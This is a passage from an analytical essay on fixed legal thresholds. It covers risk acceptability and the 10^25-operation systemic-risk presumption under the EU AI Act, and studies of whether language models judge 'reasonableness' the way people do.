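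A provider that compares its software with humans still has to decide whether to use the average dermatologist or the best one, and whether the software must do better on every metric. Some critics would require the software to outperform humans, because patients find it harder to contest a computer's decision. If the software does something that nobody did before, the provider has no human benchmark and must judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

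Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for the Act as a whole. The example supports their conclusion, since the same test is accurate enough in one part of a hospital but not in another. It does not rule out a threshold for a single use, such as replacing dermatologists' annual checks of high-risk patients. Medical regulators already set numeric thresholds for uses that narrow.

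### How much risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The wording leaves out who makes this judgment. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

The Commission's original proposal told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) that this requirement was unworkable, especially if courts read it narrowly. In the melanoma example, a provider can eliminate missed melanomas by sending all 100,000 people to a dermatologist, but that creates 99,800 false alarms. A company can also nearly always buy more data or run another trial, so it would never know when it had done enough.

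Drawing on negligence law and the EU's rules for medical devices, Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments that called for "reasonable" judgements and allowed providers to weigh costs against benefits. Under this approach, a provider would consider how likely and how serious a harm is, what another precaution would cost, and what good the system does. It could stop improving its melanoma software when another year of work would prevent very few missed cancers while keeping a useful product from patients.

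A company might weigh its own costs against other people's health and find the result reasonable. Under "as far as possible", at least, saving money doesn't count in the company's favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino partly answer this concern by asking for detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. The final Act combines the two approaches. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

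A numeric risk limit would give companies less room to decide in their own favour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such limits in other industries. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

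Koessler and colleagues write about the most capable general-purpose models, but several of their reasons for setting a risk limit in advance apply to high-risk systems too. A company that does so can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also has to act on its risk estimate, and it can spend its safety budget where the risk is greatest instead of where the latest incident happened.

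Koessler and colleagues have serious doubts about the estimates, however. Suppose that a regulator allows one death from a missed melanoma per 100,000 people screened. The 90/90 test misses 20 melanomas. If 10% of those patients die because of the delay, the test causes two deaths and fails, but if 5% do, it causes one and passes. A company whose product depends on this figure will prefer the studies that report 5%. Koessler and colleagues expect the same pressure towards artificially low estimates, so they recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. For now, they think AI companies should use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards.

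These doubts apply less to melanoma software than to the models Koessler and colleagues discuss. Cancer registries record what happens to patients diagnosed late, but nobody has a record of terrorists building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Numeric limits may therefore be more practical for many ordinary high-risk systems than for the most advanced AI.

A regulator could also combine a number with a reasonableness test, as British nuclear regulation does. Between the two British limits, an operator has to make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. For melanoma software, the regulator could ban sales below a set sensitivity for a given use, and require providers above it to make any further improvement that is worth its cost.

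### Who should decide

Standards bodies could write such limits, but Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in a 2024 article on standards under the AI Act that this would lack democratic legitimacy. Experts set standards through technical discussions that tend to exclude the public. Whether one missed melanoma is as bad as 225 false alarms is a value judgment, which an engineer on a committee has no more right to make than a patient.

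They found that one major standards body had usually avoided such questions by adopting the existing consensus. If CEN and CENELEC do the same, the companies that sell the software will decide. That is worse on the argument's own terms, because a company has even less public authority than a committee and has a financial interest in the answer.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt want the standards to require tests and public disclosure, so that people closer to each use can decide what accuracy is appropriate. For melanoma software, a hospital could compare the declared sensitivity and specificity with its patients' needs and its number of dermatologists. This would work for a hospital with statisticians, but it offers little to a job applicant screened by a high-risk system, because the employer makes the choice and the applicant is harmed by the errors. For such uses, a public authority should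 set at least a minimum accuracy. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk limits, though they write about more advanced AI.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth

The Act does set a number for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many different products. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

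Engineers often estimate the computation needed to train a model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

Training computation is easier to determine than anything a provider must decide about melanoma software, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. It can also be used without first agreeing on how to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter.

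The presumption suits that purpose because the number alone doesn't settle a model's classification. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider above the threshold can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Florida's IQ limit of 70, by contrast, ended a prisoner's claim regardless of his other evidence. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows far more about its model than the Commission does.

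A company can still deliberately stay below the threshold. If the developer in the example used 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴, and the model would probably be almost as capable. The developer could also have the model do more computation each time it answers a question, which can improve the answers without adding to the training total. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but officials first have to find out that such a model is unusually capable.

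The guidelines deal with a related problem at a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can't avoid this classification by shrinking a large model, because the smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model did.

Technical progress also makes the threshold less accurate over time, in two opposite ways. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. If they halve the computation needed, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations takes 8 × 10²⁴ and falls below the threshold. Cheaper and faster chips let more companies exceed 10²⁵ with models that are no longer among the most advanced. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models but also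 more of the ordinary ones, and raising it would exclude more of both.

The political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and also giving providers a way to rebut the classification. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

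Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months. July's amendments to the Act left the figure at 10²⁵, and the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". An outdated presumption does less damage than an outdated limit would, because providers can contest it. But if tens of providers do, the Commission's staff will have to examine each model's capabilities, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

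## Asking a language model what is reasonable

The thresholds in the AI Act, like speed limits and IQ cut-offs, are numbers fixed in advance for cases that differ. Some scholars think computers could make fixed thresholds unnecessary by working out what is reasonable in each case.

### A speed limit for one driver

According to Sheppard's summary of their 2017 article, *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expected cheap computer predictions to end the choice between rules and standards. A legislature would state only a broad objective, and a machine would turn it into "microdirectives", clear instructions that each apply to a narrow set of circumstances.

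For a driver's speed, a microdirective might work like this (the figures are invented):

1. The legislature asks for fewer road injuries without needless delay.
2. A car sends its position, the state of its tyres and its driver's record to a government system, which adds the rain and the traffic.
3. The system predicts how often such a car would have an injury crash on the next stretch of road: 300 times per billion miles at 50 mph, 390 at 55, 520 at 60 and 700 at 65.
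4. It picks the highest of these speeds at which the rate stays below 400, and the dashboard shows 55.
5. When the rain stops, the predicted rates fall and the dashboard shows 65.

The driver gets an instruction that is as clear as a posted limit and, like a legal standard, allows for the weather. But the instruction depends on the figure of 400 in the fourth step. If the system allowed 600, the same driver in the same rain could drive at 60. No prediction can supply that figure, because choosing it means deciding how many injuries a shorter journey is worth.

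Casey and Niblett expect the change to come gradually, with legislatures still passing standards and regulators using machines to translate them into specific rules. Sheppard finds this future arguably fanciful but takes seriously the economic argument that machines could make it cheaper to learn how people behave, to write a rule that changes their behaviour, and to avoid conflicts with other laws.

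### Formulas a machine could apply

Sheppard bases his objections on the premise that a machine needs a definite reading of the standard. He takes two of the readings of the reasonably prudent person test that are easiest to compute and asks whether they are reliable and fit the law.

One reading treats conduct as negligent if it falls below the average for the circumstances. Cars already record enough data to calculate many such averages, but most other activities leave fewer records. Hardly anyone knows how often fairground ride operators look up to check on riders. Even if one company has tracked its operators, their average may not apply to a different ride. A court could decline to find negligence whenever the conduct is within the margin of error, but some careless people would then escape liability only because their conduct was unusual. This reading also fits the law poorly, since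 no American state's model jury instructions direct jurors to consider average conduct.

The other reading is a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution's cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose a $100 precaution removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury. The precaution is required if the injury would cost the victim $200,000, since the expected loss is $200, but not if it would cost $50,000, since the expected loss is then only $50. Because courts compensate victims for lost earnings, a company could owe more care to rich neighbours than to poor ones.

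Louisiana is the only state that has embraced the Hand formula for ordinary negligence, and Hand doubted that anyone could put reliable numbers into it. Ordinary people don't seem to reason this way either. In experiments by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, participants found a defendant negligent 66.5% of the time when the missing precaution was worth its cost and 63.3% of the time when it was not.

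Sheppard's last objection would apply even to a machine that gave a better reading of what is reasonable. Jurors now make that decision, and replacing them would remove a long-valued form of democratic participation. He believes no technical progress can reduce this loss.

His technical doubts have held up less well. In 2021 he cited estimates that machines would need about three decades to close much of the gap with humans in understanding meaning, and another three to do the same for context. When he asked Apple's assistant Siri to set an alarm for "a reasonable wake-up time", it asked him when that was. Today's chatbots can suggest a time, so a developer no longer has to pick a formula before automating the standard. The model's answers still follow some interpretation of "reasonable" that nobody has written down.

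### Holding AI to the human standard

Rane proposes judging AI by the reasonable person standard, though she is wary of letting algorithms decide who is guilty. People increasingly use AI in areas where human behaviour has set the norm, and the law already has a way to judge humans there. Researchers mostly measure how intelligent a model is. Rane wants them also to ask what kind of mistakes it makes, and whether people could understand those mistakes, work around them and limit the damage.

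Contract law shows why a reasonableness test could be practical for chatbots. In an American case from 1907, an employee said he would leave unless his firm renewed his contract, and its president told him "go ahead, you're all right". The president later said he had never meant to renew it, but the court held that a reasonable person could have understood him that way. A court can likewise judge a chatbot's words by how a reasonable person would understand them, without deciding whether a program can intend anything. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot.

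Rane's proposal leaves the standard to people, but a developer can't convene a jury for each of a million test answers. Having another model judge them would be much cheaper, but it would work only if that model's judgments matched what people find reasonable.

### Three studies repeated with models

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether language models judge reasonableness as people do by repeating published experiments with models in place of people. He wants to help judges in cases like one from 1999, in which the judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken a Pepsi advertisement as a real offer of a fighter jet in return for reward points. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and she had no practical way to find out how they understood it.

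Each session with a model began without memory of earlier sessions. Arbel could therefore assign sessions at random to different versions of a story, as a psychologist assigns participants, and the model could not adjust its answers to match earlier ones. He ran each experiment with and without instructions to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democrat. In the first two experiments he looked mainly at how ratings changed between versions, because a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean the same as a person's.

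The first experiment repeated a study in which Jaeger asked 99 people to read stories about someone who had skipped a precaution and rate that person's negligence. The stories varied in whether 90% or 10% of people take the precaution and in whether it was worth its cost. Arbel gave the stories to seven models in 5,544 sessions. The table shows how many points each change added to the negligence rating on a 21-point scale.

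| Who gave the ratings | Precaution is common | Precaution is worth its cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| Models playing a person | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models without a role | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Medium playing a person | 7.42 | 1.69 | 4.4 |

Common practice affected the answers of both models and people more than cost did, and six of the seven models showed this pattern when answering as a person. But both effects were much larger in the models than in people, for whom the effect of cost was small enough to be due to chance.

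In the second experiment, which came from the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something only to collect reward points. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that he had consented more when told that lie. On both questions, seven of eight models' answers differed between the versions in the same direction as people's.

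The third concerned a $2.99 fee in the small print of a contract whose seller had promised no fees. Lay people thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and found it unfair. All eight models ranked the three answers in the same order, but so had lawyers, so the order can't show which group the models' judgments resemble more. Five models gave ratings closer in size to those of lay people and three gave ratings closer to those of lawyers, a split that could easily be chance.

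Arbel argues that the models must have learned from how people talk about blame, since legal textbooks stress cost over custom. This is plausible, but the original studies appeared in 2020 and 2021, so their results may have been in the models' training data, and Arbel concedes that he cannot rule this out. Running thousands of sessions doesn't solve this problem. It also doesn't make the human comparison more precise, because that still rests on Jaeger's 99 people. A stronger test would use a new study and collect the models' answers before publishing the human ones.

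### Twenty-six models and 500 people

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked for quantities instead of ratings. Their 25 questions included how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how long a traffic stop should take. About half of their 500 participants said what amount was reasonable, and the rest said what amount was ideal. Twenty-six models from six companies, instructed to give only a number, answered each question 20 times.

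The researchers conclude that the models generally track human judgement. Most of the models' answers were within the range of people's answers, but on 23 of the 25 questions the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. Some of the differences were large:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
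| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see a possible lean towards governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for one. They also write that no median was "wildly divergent", which is hard to accept for detention, where the models' figure is nine times as high.

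The models also agreed with each other far more than people did. Nearly all answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice and $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule, and for some questions the models may have recalled an actual rule. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice, and federal law gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order. If the models recalled the 90 days, that answer is weaker evidence of bias, but it also isn't an independent judgement of what is reasonable.

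The models gave uniform answers, but the questions contained almost no facts. The answers might have varied if the questions had mentioned a burst pipe or a sleeping baby. Patel and colleagues kept the questions short partly because the public is likely to ask short ones.

Across all 25 questions, the models' pattern of answers was slightly closer to that of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern, the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with non-graduates. This gap is small, and its statistical significance adds little because the test used thousands of simulated sets of answers drawn from the same small group of people.

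### What people think and what they ought to do

"Reasonable" has a descriptive sense, about what people do or think, and a normative sense, about what they should do. Most people seem to combine the two. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that the amount people call reasonable, such as the number of weeks a building project may run late, tends to fall between the amounts they consider average and ideal.

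If a future model predicted lay opinion perfectly, whether it could apply a legal standard would still depend on which sense of "reasonable" the law uses. Arbel sorts standards in this way. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer is mainly a question about what people understand, so an accurate prediction would answer most of it. When the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a quarter-century-old survey. A quick check with a model could have helped it decide whether to pay for a new one.

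In negligence cases, a model that accurately reproduces people's judgments can give the wrong answer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm after tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings. Supplying radios was not yet general practice, but Judge Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Jaeger's participants were much more lenient towards people who skipped an uncommon precaution. A model that had learned this tendency would match people's judgments, which counts as a success in Arbel's experiment, but it would be more likely to excuse the tug owners, contrary to Hand's ruling.

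The hidden fee raises a similar problem. People's belief that courts will enforce it is partly a belief about the law, and a judge has no reason to adopt a mistaken belief. Constitutional limits on the police also protect people whom a majority might not protect, so a longer traffic stop isn't constitutional just because most people would accept it.

Arbel agrees that opinion should not settle normative questions. For those questions, he would use models only to show when a court is making its own choice in saying that "no reasonable person" would think something. If a standard is both descriptive and normative, as he thinks negligence is, the model would supply the descriptive part and a human would decide the rest. The inference that a model can apply the law because it matches people's opinions therefore holds for only some standards. Even in a consumer case, someone must decide how many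 misled customers are too many.

### The choices that remain

Before using a model, a court would have to decide how closely the model must agree with people. Suppose 70% of the public thinks a driver was negligent and 30% does not. Two people picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always gave the majority answer would agree with a random person 70% of the time. It would score higher than a person because it never gave the minority answer. Only about 1.4% of twelve-person juries drawn from this public would start out unanimous that the driver was negligent (0.7¹²), so almost all juries would have to argue. Using the model instead would remove that argument, which is part of what Sheppard fears losing.

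The experiments also use different standards for agreement between models and people. Arbel mostly counts a model as aligned if its ratings move in the same direction as people's, by any amount. By that test, seven of eight models passed each part of the consent study. Patel and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers and found differences on almost every question. They also note that many models learn from overlapping data, which makes agreement among eight models weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent sources.

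The next choice is the cut-off on the model's output. When the clerk lied about the points, people rated the customer's consent at 4.72 on average on a seven-point scale, while the models' average was 2.42. A court that treated any average above the midpoint of 4 as consent would find that the customer had consented if it used people's ratings, but not if it used the models'. Verdicts usually depend on how much each factor matters, and Arbel himself concludes that models are worse at judging this than at identifying which factors matter.

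The answers also depend on the prompt and the model. In the negligence study, telling the models to play a person raised the weight of custom relative to cost from 1.3 to 2.2. Mistral Medium's answers were the closest to people's in that study, but another model's were closest on consent, and on the hidden fee Mistral Medium's were closer to the lawyers'. A lawyer with eight models and two prompts could run all sixteen combinations and show the court only the result that best supports their case.

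Arbel suggests handling evidence from language models under the procedure for court-appointed experts. The court would disclose the model and prompt, and both sides could challenge them and propose others. The judge would still have to choose a model and prompt, much as each programmer in the speeding experiment had to decide what counted as one offence. A court system could fix the model, prompt and cut-off in advance to prevent people from picking whichever settings gave the answer they wanted. Together, these settings would work as a fixed threshold that no legislature had debated.

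### Knowing the threshold in advance

Montana's highest court struck down the state's speed law partly because drivers could not tell how fast was too fast. A microdirective would partly solve that problem by showing the driver a number before she chooses her speed. But she couldn't look up the number the day before, or tell whether a low limit was due to the rain or to her own record. If a model judged her speed only afterwards, she would have no number to follow while driving.

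People can't find out a jury's threshold before they act, but if a court published its model and prompt, they could query the model first. This would help a company planning a warning label more than a driver approaching a bend. The answer would also depend on how the person described the facts, and people would soon learn which descriptions produced favorable answers. To keep the answers stable, the court would have to stay with one version of the model even as public opinion changed. If the court let the developer update the model, conduct that had been reasonable could become negligent within a month without any change in the law.

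American courts seldom strike down laws for vagueness, and Sheppard notes that the doctrine matters mainly for criminal punishment and restrictions on speech. A company facing a negligence claim would therefore probably gain little by arguing that it could not have known the model's threshold, though the same argument would be much stronger for someone facing prison.

Officials could also look for the threshold themselves. A jury decides a case once, but officials could give a model the same case at 84 mph, then at 83 and so on until its answer changes. The state could publish the results for common roads and kinds of weather, which would give drivers fair notice but would also bring back a table of speed limits.
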